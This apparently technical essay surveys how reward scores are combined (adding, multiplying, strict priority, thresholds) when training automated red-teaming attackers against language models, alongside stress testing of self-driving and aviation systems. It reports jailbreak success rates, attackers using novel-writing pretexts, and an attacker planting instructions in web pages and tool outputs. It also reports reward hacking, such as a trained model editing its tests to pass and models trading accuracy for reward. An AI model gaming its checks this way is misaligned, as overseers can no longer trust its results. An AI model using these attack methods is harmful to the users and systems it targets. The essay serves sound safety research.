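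### When one score varies more than another

Equal weights don't give two scores equal influence if one varies much more than the other. Suppose the attacker's attempts at a goal have success scores with a standard deviation of 0.05, and scores for the quality of the prompt with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the two are independent, the variance of their sum is

0.05² + 0.3² = 0.0025 + 0.09 = 0.0925

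Suppose success and quality scores are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.3. Success then supplies 0.0025 of the summed score's variance of 0.0925, or 2.7%. An attempt that is one standard deviation better on success and one worse on quality lowers the sum by 0.25, so the attacker learns almost entirely from prompt quality. Success scores are likely to vary this little when the target is strong, because most attempts then score close to zero on success.

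The spread matters so much because these attackers learn from differences between attempts. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, has the model attempt the same task several times and standardizes each attempt's reward within the group. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. A score that is the same for every attempt therefore has no effect, however large its weight.

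Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO also discards information when it standardizes the total. In an example with two attempts and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, one attempt earns neither reward. The advantages are then −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other attempt earns one reward or both. Their remedy, GDPO, standardizes each reward separately within the group before adding them. Earning both rewards now gives an advantage of 1.41, twice that of earning one. GDPO then standardizes the totals across the whole training batch.

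The experiments trained small models to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Over five runs with the smallest model, average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 32.8%, and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. The gains are modest, but only the standardization changed, so they are evidence about the combining rule.

Bullwinkel and colleagues applied the same remedy to red teaming in AdvGRPO, in June 2026. The attacker's reward had a channel for the target's reply, with a weight of 1, and a channel for the attacker's own prompt, with a weight of 0.5. Models that reason before answering had a third channel for their reasoning, also with a weight of 0.5. In the example above, applying the first two weights to the raw scores would give success 10% of the variance, while standardizing the scores first would give it 80%.

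Within each channel, AdvGRPO multiplies. The judge marks the target's reply from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the goal (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d), and the channel's score is

a·(c + d)/200

A harmful, detailed reply on the wrong subject, with marks of 1 for relevance, 10 for harm and 10 for detail, scores only 0.1 out of 1, whereas a plain average would give it 0.7. The prompt channel works similarly, so a fluent prompt that abandons its goal scores close to zero. But the sum inside the brackets still lets detail make up for a lack of harm. A long, relevant, harmless reply, with marks of 10, 0 and 10, scores 0.5. Adding the channels also lets a well-written prompt earn some reward even if the target refuses it.

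With up to five turns per goal against GPT-4.1, the best of the resulting attackers met 91% of the goals in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The same model met 60% before training. A reasoning model trained as an attacker went from 0.5% to 71% with a single message. These gains come from the whole training method, so they are weak evidence about the effect of standardization in particular.

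In a separate test, Bullwinkel and colleagues isolated the effect of standardizing each channel. They trained an attacker and a target against each other with and without standardization, then tried other people's attacks on the trained target. Without standardization, the success rate rose from 21.8% to 30.4% for attacks from the WildJailbreak collection and from 22.9% to 27.3% for those from DAN. They describe these increases as sharp, but each average comes from only three runs, and the WildJailbreak results without standardization had a standard deviation of 14.9 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The test also measured how well the target resisted attacks, not which attacks the attacker found.

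Standardizing didn't prevent mode collapse either, which is unsurprising since no channel rewarded novelty. The attacker presented almost every request as research for a thriller or crime novel. Adding an entropy bonus led it to also try documentaries, screenplays and training courses, but these were still fictional or professional pretexts, and the success rate fell from 84% to 73%. With a maximum weight of 0.1, the bonus kept the attacker's choices moderately varied, but at 0.15 the text became incoherent.

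Standardizing also can't create a signal when every attempt at a goal scores zero on success. The success channel then contributes nothing for that goal, and the attacker learns from prompt quality alone. If the success scores differ only slightly, dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the differences, including any that are just noise from the judge.

Even with standardized scores, training may favour whichever score is easier to raise. Liu and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within the limit. The models learned to be brief within about 100 training steps, and their accuracy fell at first. Cutting the weight on the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how often they exceeded the limit, but cutting it to 0.25 made a clear difference. Giving the length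 reward only when the answer was correct worked better. Since both rewards are either 0 or 1, this amounts to multiplying the length reward by the correctness reward before adding it. With GDPO, this change raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

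## What is found and missed when scores are multiplied?

In December 2024, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI multiplied the scores in their attacker's reward instead of adding them. They found that this was the most effective way to make the attacker optimize for all the criteria together.

### A reward made entirely of factors

Beutel and colleagues used a language model to produce thousands of goals, such as getting the target to explain how to embezzle money. Each goal came with an example attack, which rarely worked, and a yes-or-no question about the target's reply. A judge model answered the question, and the probability it gave to "yes" was the score for that goal. In training, the attacker made five attempts in a row at each goal and could see its earlier ones. Each attempt earned

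success × similarity to the example × difference in style × length factor

Because the examples differed from one another, the similarity factor kept the attacker's attempts spread over many subjects. It applied only to the first attempt at a goal, and the style factor only to later attempts, so at most three factors varied at a time. Beutel and colleagues added the length factor because the attacker could raise its diversity score by padding attacks with arbitrary text. They also thought short attacks were more worth finding, since real people are more likely to come up with them. But they considered length less important than the other criteria, so its factor could at most halve the total, falling from 1 for a short attack to 0.5 for a long one.

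The style factor was much harsher. Beutel and colleagues measured how much an attempt differed from its most similar predecessor, subtracted the batch average, divided by the standard deviation plus 0.1, and put the result through a steep S-shaped curve. If the standard deviation is 0.1, an attempt one standard deviation more original than average gets a factor of 0.92, and an attempt one standard deviation less original gets 0.08. When this factor is multiplied by the success score, the less original attempt gets 0.08 even if it fully succeeds, while the more original one gets 0.09 with a success score of only 0.1. Adding the success score and the style factor would put the less original attempt first, by 1.08 to 1.02.

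The target was GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, and the attackers were about the size of the older GPT-3.5, so the success rates are weak evidence about current models. Each attacker made ten attempts at each of 654 new goals, and a general moderation classifier labeled the unsafe replies. The figures are averages over three training runs, except those for the untrained attacker.

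| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown the example attack | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained on success, with a length penalty | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Trained on the curiosity-driven sum | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Trained on the product, one attempt per goal | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Trained on the full product | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Training on success alone produced nearly the same attack every time. Training on the full product of the scores made the attacks seven times as diverse but lowered their success rate by 17 percentage points. Tava found that attacks resembling earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those resembling earlier failures, which is one reason a search can narrow in this way.

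The table doesn't establish that multiplying works better than adding, even though its results favor multiplying. The curiosity-driven attacker got no reward for meeting its assigned goal or staying near the example, and it wasn't trained to make several attempts in a row. Its success rate also varied widely across the three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.42. The appendices include one run for each version with some of the factors removed, but no run added the same factors together instead of multiplying them, so the published experiments don't test whether multiplying is better, though it may well be.

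### Two success scores that were averaged

In the same reward, Beutel and colleagues averaged two measures of success for the jailbreaking task, then multiplied that average by the other factors. One measure was the moderation classifier, which responds to any unsafe content, and the other was the judge's answer to the question about the assigned goal.

The attacker largely ignored the goal. On the goal-specific question, the success rate was 0.15 for the attacker trained on one attempt per goal and 0.03 for those trained on several. The full method's success rate on the moderation classifier was 0.79, so at least 95% of its successes were unsafe replies of some other kind. A developer would have learned very little from them about whether the target would explain embezzlement.

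Averaging made this possible because an unsafe reply on the wrong subject still earned up to half of the success score. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this kind of drift in an idealized version of GRPO. Suppose one kind of attack always earns the easy score and never the hard one, while another earns the hard score nine times in ten and never the easy one. Adding the scores gives the first kind an average of 1 and the second 0.9. Training therefore shifts the attacker toward the first kind, even if it starts out using the second more often. The paper proves that the same shift happens under any rule that treats the two scores alike and gives some reward for either one alone, as long as the easy score is earned more reliably.

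The proof doesn't cover a pure product because a product gives no reward for one score alone. In this example, however, it rewards neither kind of attack, so it doesn't train the attacker to learn the harder one. Multiplying the two success scores could have caused the same problem for Beutel and colleagues, whose untrained attacker drew an unsafe reply of any kind only 1% of the time. They mention multiplication as an alternative that would change how the attacker learns, but don't report trying it.

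The goal-specific score could work well by itself. In a second task, the attacker planted instructions in web pages and tool outputs to make the target do something its user hadn't asked for. No general classifier can recognize this, so the goal-specific question was the only measure of success. The full method reached 0.35 on it, but many of these goals were harmless, such as including a particular phrase, so the target may have resisted them less.

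### The harmonic mean as a stricter product

Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RedTopic*, combined scores with the harmonic mean, written here as H(a, b). Their attacker received an everyday text, such as an anecdote from Reddit, and wrote a harmful request set in that context. The main scores were the harmfulness of the reply (s), how far its topic differed from earlier ones (t), and how closely the reply matched the everyday text (c). A fourth score, v, measured variety of wording and sentence meaning. The combined score was

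H(H(s, t), c) if v is above 0.4, and v · H(H(s, t), c) otherwise

The harmonic mean mainly rewards raising the weaker score. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.9, raising b to 1.0 lifts the harmonic mean only from 0.180 to 0.182, while raising a to 0.2 lifts it to 0.327. The same changes would raise the product from 0.09 to 0.10 and 0.18, respectively. The variety score takes effect abruptly at 0.4, so an attack just below that level loses 60% of its combined score and one just above it loses nothing.

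Ding and colleagues also trained attackers with other versions of the reward, so their paper is one of the few that compare combining rules in red teaming. When they added the weighted scores, the diversity scores outweighed harmfulness and fluency. When they merged all six scores into one harmonic mean, training favoured the easier ones. The harmonic mean helped most when it combined competing scores, such as harmfulness and topic diversity, and less when it combined different measures of diversity. They show these results only in a plot, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

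Merging all six scores favoured the easy ones, which is surprising because the harmonic mean gives the most credit for raising the lowest score. One possible explanation is that an attacker can only learn from improvements it happens to find. If no attempt raises the hardest score, the attempts differ only in their easier scores.

The combined score was one term in a weighted sum that also rewarded fluency, unusual word choices and staying close to the original model. A high score on one term could therefore still make up for a low score on another, which the harmonic mean was meant to prevent. With a standard training method, the attacker became more fluent early on and was then slow to improve its combined score when doing so reduced fluency. Standardizing each reward separately and varying the weights during training reduced the standard deviation of the success rate from 15.9 to 7.7 percentage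 points.

Against GPT-4o, removing the score for matching the everyday text raised the attacker's success rate from 23.6% to 61.8%, but topic diversity fell from 0.136 to 0.028. Nearly all the failures the attacker then found were on a few topics, because it no longer had to work within whatever setting the text supplied.

### Direct comparisons with adding

The clearest comparisons come from training models for tasks other than red teaming. In *Right in the Right Way* (July 2026), Damani, Puri and colleagues trained models with two scores. One came from a program that checked whether an answer passed its tests, and the other was a second model's estimate of the probability that a human had written the answer. They tried both adding and multiplying the scores.

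On one task, the model solved arithmetic puzzles and returned its solution along with the test file, so it could cheat by editing the tests. The second model easily recognized such answers, but under the sum they still earned the full mark for passing. Suppose a cheating answer scores 1 for passing the tests and 0.05 from the second model, while an honest correct answer scores 1 and 0.5. The sums are 1.05 and 1.5, so cheating earns 70% as much as solving the puzzle and is far easier. The products are 0.05 and 0.5, so cheating earns only 10% as much. In the experiment, the product did much better than the sum on this task.

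On the other task, repairing faulty programs, the two rules performed about equally well. Damani and colleagues explain that small edits both looked human and kept most of the original program intact, so even adding the scores encouraged good repairs. The choice of rule mattered when it was easy to cheat on one score and the other could detect the cheating. An attacker that fools the success judge is much like the model that edits its tests. Multiplying helps if a second judge gives the trick a low score, but not if the same strange text fools both judges, as the muddled questions did in the curiosity-driven experiments.

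Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found a similar difference when they tried to shorten a model's answers. Adding a length penalty reduced task performance at every weight they tried, because the model could always gain by writing less. Multiplying the task reward by a length factor avoided this.

Multiplication can also be limited to the secondary criteria. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) reports on the tool-using model that could earn points for grounding a wrong answer. As training continued with the summed score, the model's reward rose to about 0.50 while its accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma then left the correctness reward unchanged and multiplied all the other terms by a gate that is closed for a wrong answer and opens gradually as the answer improves. After this change,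 the model stopped gaining reward at the expense of accuracy.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, October 2026) tested a veto, a cruder form of multiplying scores. The researchers had trained an image-generation model on a human-preference score, and it had learned to insert garbled text that nobody had asked for and to drift towards photographs when the user wanted an illustration. They built detectors for both faults and used them in two ways. One version added a reward for passing the detectors. The other cancelled any positive preference reward when a detector found a fault, but gave nothing extra for a clean image.

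The veto clearly outperformed addition. Images from the vetoed model beat those from the original model in 63.5% of comparisons, against 52.6% for the additive version. With a different preference score, the figures were 57.1% and 41.9%. Each result comes from a single training run, and the remaining rewards were still added. But the veto did not raise the overall win rate above that of a model trained without any detectors, which won 64.2% and 58.1%. These two models lost to the original on different prompts, though. The vetoed model won more often because of clean text and faithfulness to the request, while the model without detectors did especially well on composition and style.

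### Failures that a product hides

Multiplying the scores gives a low total to realistic inputs that rarely cause a failure. Suppose the shop's chatbot falsely promises a refund to one in fifty customers who ask an ordinary question about a gift card. The question has a success score of 0.02 and a realism score of 1, so its total is 0.02, which ranks below the gibberish suffix from the first example at 0.049. Yet if 10,000 customers ask the question every month, the chatbot will make about 200 false promises, while perhaps nobody will ever send the gibberish. The ranking is partly due to the realism score, which rates the ordinary question as only twenty times as realistic as the gibberish.

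A judge's mistake can also hide a real failure from the search. Suppose four judges score each attack, and each independently gives a good attack a score wrongly close to zero 5% of the time. At least one judge will make this mistake on about 19% of good attacks (1 − 0.95⁴), and multiplying the scores will remove almost all of the reward for those attacks. With an equal-weight average, one such mistake would lower the reward by at most a quarter of its maximum.

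Random mistakes do limited damage, because the attacker will probably try something similar again. But if the fluency judge consistently treats missing punctuation as gibberish, the attacker will learn to avoid messages like "wheres my refund its been 3 wks", and the search will miss whatever failures they cause. When Ban and colleagues applied their detectors to every prompt, including those where the user wanted the supposed fault, the misplaced vetoes lowered the win rate from 63.5% to 55.9% with one preference score but hardly changed it with the other.

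Several moderate scores also multiply to a low total. Four scores of 0.8 give 0.41, slightly less than three perfect scores and one of 0.42. This affects what the attacker learns, because training maximizes the average total. An attacker that gets a perfect total half the time and zero otherwise averages 0.5, which is better than scoring 0.8 on all four criteria every time. The product may therefore favour an unreliable method that sometimes produces excellent attacks over one that reliably produces good ones.

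The most serious problem arises when the target is strong. If every attempt at a goal has a success score of zero, every product is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that goal. A sum would still reward prompts that score higher on the other objectives. Success scores slightly above zero may not help much. At 0.02, improving realism from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the product by only 0.012. Li, Lou and colleagues count this weak reward as an advantage when shortening answers, because the model first learns to do the task and only then to be brief. But in red teaming, an attacker that seldom succeeds gets little guidance on realism.

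Standardizing the totals doesn't solve this, because it magnifies the judge's errors too. Suppose one attempt scores 0.01 for success and 0.8 for realism, and another scores 0.02 and 0.5. The second has the higher product (0.010 versus 0.008) because of a difference in success that may be noise.

### Giving the attacker something to learn from

One remedy is to keep a factor above a floor. Beutel and colleagues did this with length because they had found that rewards close to zero hurt training. *David vs. Goliath* (2026), which trains one AI agent to attack another, keeps its gibberish factor at 0.1 or above. If f is the floor on realism, the reward becomes

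s · (f + (1 − f)·r) = f·s + (1 − f)·s·r

so the floor puts back a reward for success alone. With a floor of 0.1, fully successful gibberish can still earn a tenth of the maximum. That may be enough for an attacker to start from and then improve, whereas the floor of 0.5 in the refund example let the gibberish suffix take second place. Putting the floor under success instead would give the attacker a reward for realism alone, and it could earn that by asking about opening hours.

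Partial credit rewards the attacker for attempts that nearly work. *David vs. Goliath* adds a score for the coherence of the attacker's strategy to the score for success, then multiplies the total by penalties for giving up, drawing a refusal and writing gibberish. Removing the partial credit cut the success rate on the paper's hardest held-out tasks from 67.0% to 58.5%. The risk is that a perfectly coherent failure can score as high as an incoherent success, because both scores go up to 1.

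Extra rewards make less difference when the attacker already gets graded feedback. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (2026) rewarded an attacker for how closely the target's replies resembled a reference answer, so even failed attempts received different scores. A bonus for passing a set level of resemblance produced no measurable improvement.

The geometric mean corrects the shrinkage from having many factors. The fourth root of 0.41 is 0.8, so an attack that scores 0.8 on everything gets 0.8 overall. The ranking of individual attacks stays the same, but averages across attacks change. The attacker that alternates between perfect and worthless attacks still averages 0.5, and now does worse than the one that reliably scores 0.8. The geometric mean also spreads out very small totals, raising 0.0001 to 0.1 and 0.0016 to 0.2, but a total of exactly zero stays at zero. The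 harmonic mean changes the ranking of individual attacks, giving 0.80 to the attack with four equal scores and 0.74 to the one with three perfect scores and a 0.42.

None of these formulas helps much if the attacker never comes close to succeeding. Verma warns that a correctness gate has the same limit, and suggests first training the model on good examples or starting with easier tasks. *SEMA* (2026) uses a similar warm start, tuning its attacker until it reliably writes multi-turn attack plans without refusing before beginning reinforcement learning. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) reports that strict reward conditions early in training tend to trap the attacker in a few strategies, so it first rewards the attacker for staying on its goal and varying its prompts. This early variety matters later because a multiplied score can only reinforce kinds of attack that the attacker still tries.

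## What is found and missed when one score has strict priority?

Almost any car can crash if its surroundings are hostile enough, such as when an oncoming driver swerves into its lane at the last moment. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. A disturbance is anything in the surroundings that varies by chance, such as an error in a sensor reading or a pedestrian's change of pace. The attacker chooses the disturbances in a simulator at each time step, and a probability model gives the likelihood of each disturbance. Failure has strict priority over likelihood, which is used only to rank the failures.

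### How a penalty becomes a priority rule

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, set out the reward for each time step:

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The system fails | 0 |
| Time runs out without a failure | −(penalty + weight × distance from failure) |
| Neither | Log-probability of the disturbance |

The distance might be the gap between a car and a pedestrian. This distance helps the attacker early on, when none of its attempts cause a failure, because a near miss scores better than a wide one. Adding the log-probabilities gives the log-probability of the whole sequence.

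The total is a sum, but a large enough penalty gives failure strict priority over likelihood. Suppose one sequence ends in a failure and has a log-probability of −40, while another ends without one and has a log-probability of −3. Ignoring distance, a penalty of 10,000 gives the failure a score of −40 and the other sequence −10,003. With a penalty of 20, the other sequence gets −23 and scores higher than the failure. The failure scores higher whenever the penalty is larger than the gap between the two log-probabilities, here 37. Failures incur no penalty, so they are ranked against each other by likelihood alone.

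An infinite penalty, which Koren and colleagues use in one example, enforces strict priority exactly. But it also gives every non-failure the same score, so the attacker can't learn from near misses.

A finite penalty can be too small. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a self-driving truck by adding noise to its estimate of where a nearby car was. The log-probabilities were in the thousands in magnitude, so a penalty of 500 was small by comparison. Raising it to 10,000 increased the share of runs that ended in a collision from 45% to 96%, but the average log-probability fell from about −2,470 to −5,360. The increase was uneven (72% at 1,000 but 55% at 5,000), and each setting had only 300 training episodes.

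The fall in likelihood is to be expected because the attacker is trained on average reward. With a penalty of 10,000, each extra percentage point of collisions changes that average as much as 100 units of log-probability. An attacker that crashes the truck reliably with very unlikely noise can therefore score higher than one that crashes it occasionally with likely noise. The reward gives failure priority when ranking individual sequences, but an attacker's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it succeeds and how likely its disturbances are.

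### Near-collisions in the air and at a crosswalk

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They drew 100 two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model of radar data, and the attacker chose the pilots' manoeuvres except when a pilot was following the system's instructions. A failure meant the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. With 2,000 search iterations per encounter, the attacker produced failures in 18 of the 100 encounters, while random simulation with the same computing time found none. With three aircraft and 1,000 iterations, the attacker produced failures in 25 of 100 encounters.

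Some of the failures were useful to find. In one, three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and instructions to follow the same vertical rate, a problem the developers were already working on. Many others required a coincidence, such as one aircraft turning hard while the other descended steeply, and Lee and colleagues judged them very rare in practice. One had a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Even the most likely failure of a very safe system may be too unlikely to matter much.

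Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, simulated a car approaching a crosswalk. The attacker controlled the pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors. A run that ended without a collision was penalised 100,000 plus 10,000 for each metre between car and pedestrian. They divided the possible starting conditions into 32 regions. Starting from the centre of each region, a tree search found collisions in 21, and a neural network trained across all the regions found them in 25. The best collision scored −146 with the tree search and −99 with the network. Scores nearer zero mean more typical behaviour. The penalty was hundreds of times larger than these scores, so failure had priority, but the most likely collision found still depended on the search method.

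Giving the search more options can even make its result worse. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, altered the camera images that a neural network used to steer a taxiing aircraft, to make it leave the taxiway. When the search could choose between two alterations at each step, it found a failure with a log-likelihood of −148. When it could choose among six, including the original two, the likeliest failure it found had a log-likelihood of −250, even though the −148 failure was still available.

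### Why the same failure keeps coming back

Even a perfect search for the likeliest failures would return near-duplicates. Suppose the likeliest failure has a log-probability of −40, and a hundred slight variations on it lie between −40 and −41. The likeliest failure of an unrelated kind has a log-probability of −45. If the search returns its 100 best results, all of them will be versions of the first failure.

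The unrelated kind may still be more common. A sequence at −45 is about 150 times less likely than one at −40, but if the unrelated kind can happen in 100,000 slightly different ways, it will occur at least six times as often as all versions of the first kind combined. The search therefore over-samples the first kind relative to both its share of distinct failures and how often it occurs in use.

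*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports this repetition in a simulation with two cars and two pedestrians. A search using the standard reward found 25 failures, and in every one a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped, so the car could not have prevented the failure.

The standard reward doesn't account for severity either. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they don't distinguish between degrees of failure, and that once the attacker finds a failure, the rest of the search goes into making that failure more likely. In the truck tests, severe collisions were less likely than minor ones, so ranking by likelihood would favour the minor ones.

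### Adding fault, difference and severity

Corso and colleagues redefined failure so that a collision counted only if the car had broken formal driving rules for more than a minimum share of the time. In a test with one pedestrian, most collisions under the standard reward were not the car's fault. Under the new definition, every collision involved some improper driving by the car, and in most the car drove improperly for more than a quarter of the time. Strict priority helps here because an unavoidable collision is the wrong kind of failure, and a high likelihood can't make up for that.

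They also tried a bonus for failures whose paths differed from those of earlier failures. In the simulation with two cars, the 25 results then included 15 caused by pedestrians, 4 in which a car failed to brake for a pedestrian, and 6 in which one car followed another too closely. The search algorithm and the number of iterations stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the reward made the difference, although it comes from only one set of 25 results for each version. Failures still outranked non-failures, but the reward now ranked failures by a weighted sum of likelihood and difference, which again requires choosing a weight.

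Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, added severity. They tested software that turns a list of waypoints into a flight path, and counted a failure when two ways of calculating the length of a turn disagreed by more than a set amount. The size of the disagreement gave the severity, which they scaled to be comparable with the log-likelihood. The reward was

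100 × (log-likelihood + severity) for a failure, and log-likelihood − distance from failure otherwise

In 5,000 runs, the search by Moss and colleagues produced 4,394 failures, compared with 5 for random simulation and 24 for the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the most dangerous inputs. However, many of the 4,394 came from placing the same waypoint twice in a row, and Moss and colleagues note that some may differ only slightly from each other. They report no run without the severity term, so the effect of that term alone is unknown.

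The factor of 100 can also rank a mild failure below a near miss. Suppose a sequence has a log-likelihood of −50 and causes a failure with a severity of 10. Its reward is 100 × (−50 + 10), or −4,000. An equally likely near miss at a distance of 10 has a reward of −60. The factor is meant as a bonus, but it becomes a penalty when the severity is smaller than the absolute value of the log-likelihood, because it then multiplies a negative total.

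### Sampling failures instead of ranking them

A search can avoid the pull towards one failure by drawing failures at random, each in proportion to its probability:

chance of drawing x ∝ fails(x) · p(x)

Here fails(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and p(x) is the probability of the sequence. The product of these two scores is used for sampling instead of ranking. In the example with two kinds of failure, most of the sample would come from the second kind, because it is more common overall.

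Warner and colleagues tried this on the truck with a diffusion model, which learns to generate examples by removing noise from random data. They repeatedly generated sequences, kept the 30% that came closest to a collision, and retrained the model on those. After training, the methods compared as follows, where severity is the squared difference in speed at impact.

| | Runs ending in a collision | Average log-probability of collisions | Average severity | Computing cost per collision |
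|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 0 of 2,000 | – | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 95% of 300 | −2,870 | 165 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion sampling | 3% of 300 | −1,491 | 115 | $0.52 |

The method designed to find the most likely failure found much less likely failures than the sampler did. The penalty is a plausible explanation. Warner and colleagues set it to 5,000 for these runs, so raising the collision rate from 3% to 95% reduces the average penalty per run by about 4,600, far more than the roughly 1,400 lost in log-probability.

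Warner and colleagues also describe the sampler's failures as more diverse, but the evidence for this is weak. The sampler caused only nine collisions in the final test, and the truck could not have avoided four of them. The detailed analysis of failure types covers only the collisions from adaptive stress testing. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) provides broader support. On five test problems, its method's samples matched the true distribution of failures more closely than those of the comparison methods. Even a sample that matches this distribution will contain few examples of a rare kind of failure, however severe.

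### When success is a matter of degree

A less precise success score tends to produce more ties, which gives the second score more influence. A collision either happens or it doesn't, so many sequences tie on success and likelihood decides among them. The decimal success scores in the refund example had no ties, so the gibberish suffix won. If the judge instead gave only a yes or no, with yes for scores of 0.5 or above, the suffix, the role-play and the two odd requests would tie, and the request about somebody else's gift would win on realism. With a threshold of 0.3, the ordinary question about a late parcel would win.

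In *Epsilon-Lexicase Selection for Regression*, La Cava, Spector and Danai (2019) used evolutionary search to find equations that fit data. To select each parent, they went through the data points in random order, keeping only the equations with the lowest error on each point, until one equation was left. In one problem with 2,195 data points, no two equations had exactly the same error, so typically a single point decided the selection and the other 2,194 had no effect.

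Their remedy was a tolerance that also kept candidates close to the best. When the tolerance allowed errors up to 50% larger than the best, the typical selection still used only one data point. This version produced its most accurate equations when it allowed errors up to six times the best. A version that accepted any error below a fixed limit had the opposite problem when the limit was too generous, because nearly everything passed and selection became almost random. La Cava and colleagues therefore also set the tolerance automatically, based on the spread of errors in the current pool, and this gave the most accurate equations across their test problems. Their order of priority changed with every selection, whereas a red-teaming search would always put success first, but without ties the lower-ranked scores would likewise have no effect.

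Grouping by rank is another kind of tolerance. *Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming* (2013) describes sorting candidates by their main score and dividing them into a fixed number of groups, so that a second score can decide between candidates in the same group. If the groups are of equal size, replacing every attack's main score with its square root leaves the groups unchanged, because the attacks stay in the same order. The drawback is that two nearly identical attacks can end up in different groups.

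### Carrying the method over to language models

*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adapts adaptive stress testing to language models, but its reward adds the objectives together instead of giving success strict priority. The reward sums a score from 0 to 1 for how unsafe the reply is, a similar score for the prompt and reply together, and a weighted term for how likely the target model is to write the prompt itself. Because there is no large penalty for failing to draw an unsafe reply, a very likely prompt can make up for a harmless reply. Varying the weight on likelihood from 0 to 1 showed a trade-off between success and perplexity. At a weight of 0.25, 39% of replies from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B were unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the best of the other methods.

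A search with strict priority would first find a prompt that works, then accept only edits that make it more fluent and still work. Hardy and colleagues discuss a related approach that generates prompts and then filters them for low perplexity, but they object that it is resource-intensive.

Judge errors would probably be a bigger problem. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand. A search through ordinary messages will soon find one of these errors, and because the message is ordinary, it will outrank every real failure that needs an unusual prompt. Searching longer makes this worse, since the attacker will find ever more ordinary messages that the judge gets wrong.

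Simulators have a version of this problem, because a crude one can show crashes that would not happen in a more accurate one. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, search in a crude simulator first, then try to reproduce each failure in a detailed one and discard it if they can't. In one test, this cut the number of detailed simulation steps needed to find a failure from 44,800 to 19,760. A red team could similarly use a judge that takes little compute during the search, then check each success with a more careful judge before trying to make it fluent.

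## What is found and missed when scores only have to pass a threshold?

A reply that a classifier scores 0.96 for toxicity isn't necessarily worse than one it scores 0.83. Such scores often express the classifier's confidence, and a person might rank the two replies in the opposite order. Zhao and colleagues therefore argued that a search should count both as equal successes, and that seeking the highest scores reduces variety. Their method, DiveR-CT, keeps success at a set level and maximizes novelty.

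### A weight that adjusts itself

The curiosity-driven attacker earned a sum of success, novelty and a gibberish penalty, all with fixed weights. DiveR-CT keeps the novelty terms as the thing to maximize and turns the other two scores into constraints:

average success ≥ 0.7 and average gibberish ≤ 0.1

Zhao and colleagues also tried success thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so they gave each constraint its own weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. Leaving out the small terms for entropy and closeness to the reference model, the reward for an attack with success score s and gibberish score g is

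novelty + λ·(s − 0.7) − μ·(g − 0.1)

At any one moment this is still a weighted sum. But the multipliers λ and μ change during training, rising while their constraint is unmet and falling once it is met. After each batch of 256 attacks, the update (apart from a small momentum term) multiplies λ by

exp(0.2 · λ · (0.7 − average success in the batch))

If λ is 1, a batch with an average success of 0.5 raises it to about 1.04, and a batch with an average of 0.9 lowers it to about 0.96.

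This helps when the target improves. Against the shop's retrained chatbot, equal weights favoured a harmless new request (0 for success, 0.5 for novelty) over the shopkeeper role-play (0.3 and 0.1). Under the constraint, average success would fall below 0.7, so λ would rise, and once it passed 1.33 the role-play would again get a higher reward. Against the old chatbot, where the role-play scored 0.9 for success, λ would fall, and below 0.44 the attacker would get a higher reward for trying something new.

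In practice λ may never settle. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, it rose quickly to its cap at the start and later rose and fell in waves, slightly behind the changes in success. They believe, but didn't test, that the waves help by pushing the attacker off its current topic and then rewarding it for finding another that works.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows why a weight might need to keep changing. In the paper's example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible in the space between them. With any fixed weights, at least one of the highest-scoring strategies never visits one of the regions. Adjustable weights prevent this, because the weight on a neglected region rises until the agent goes there.

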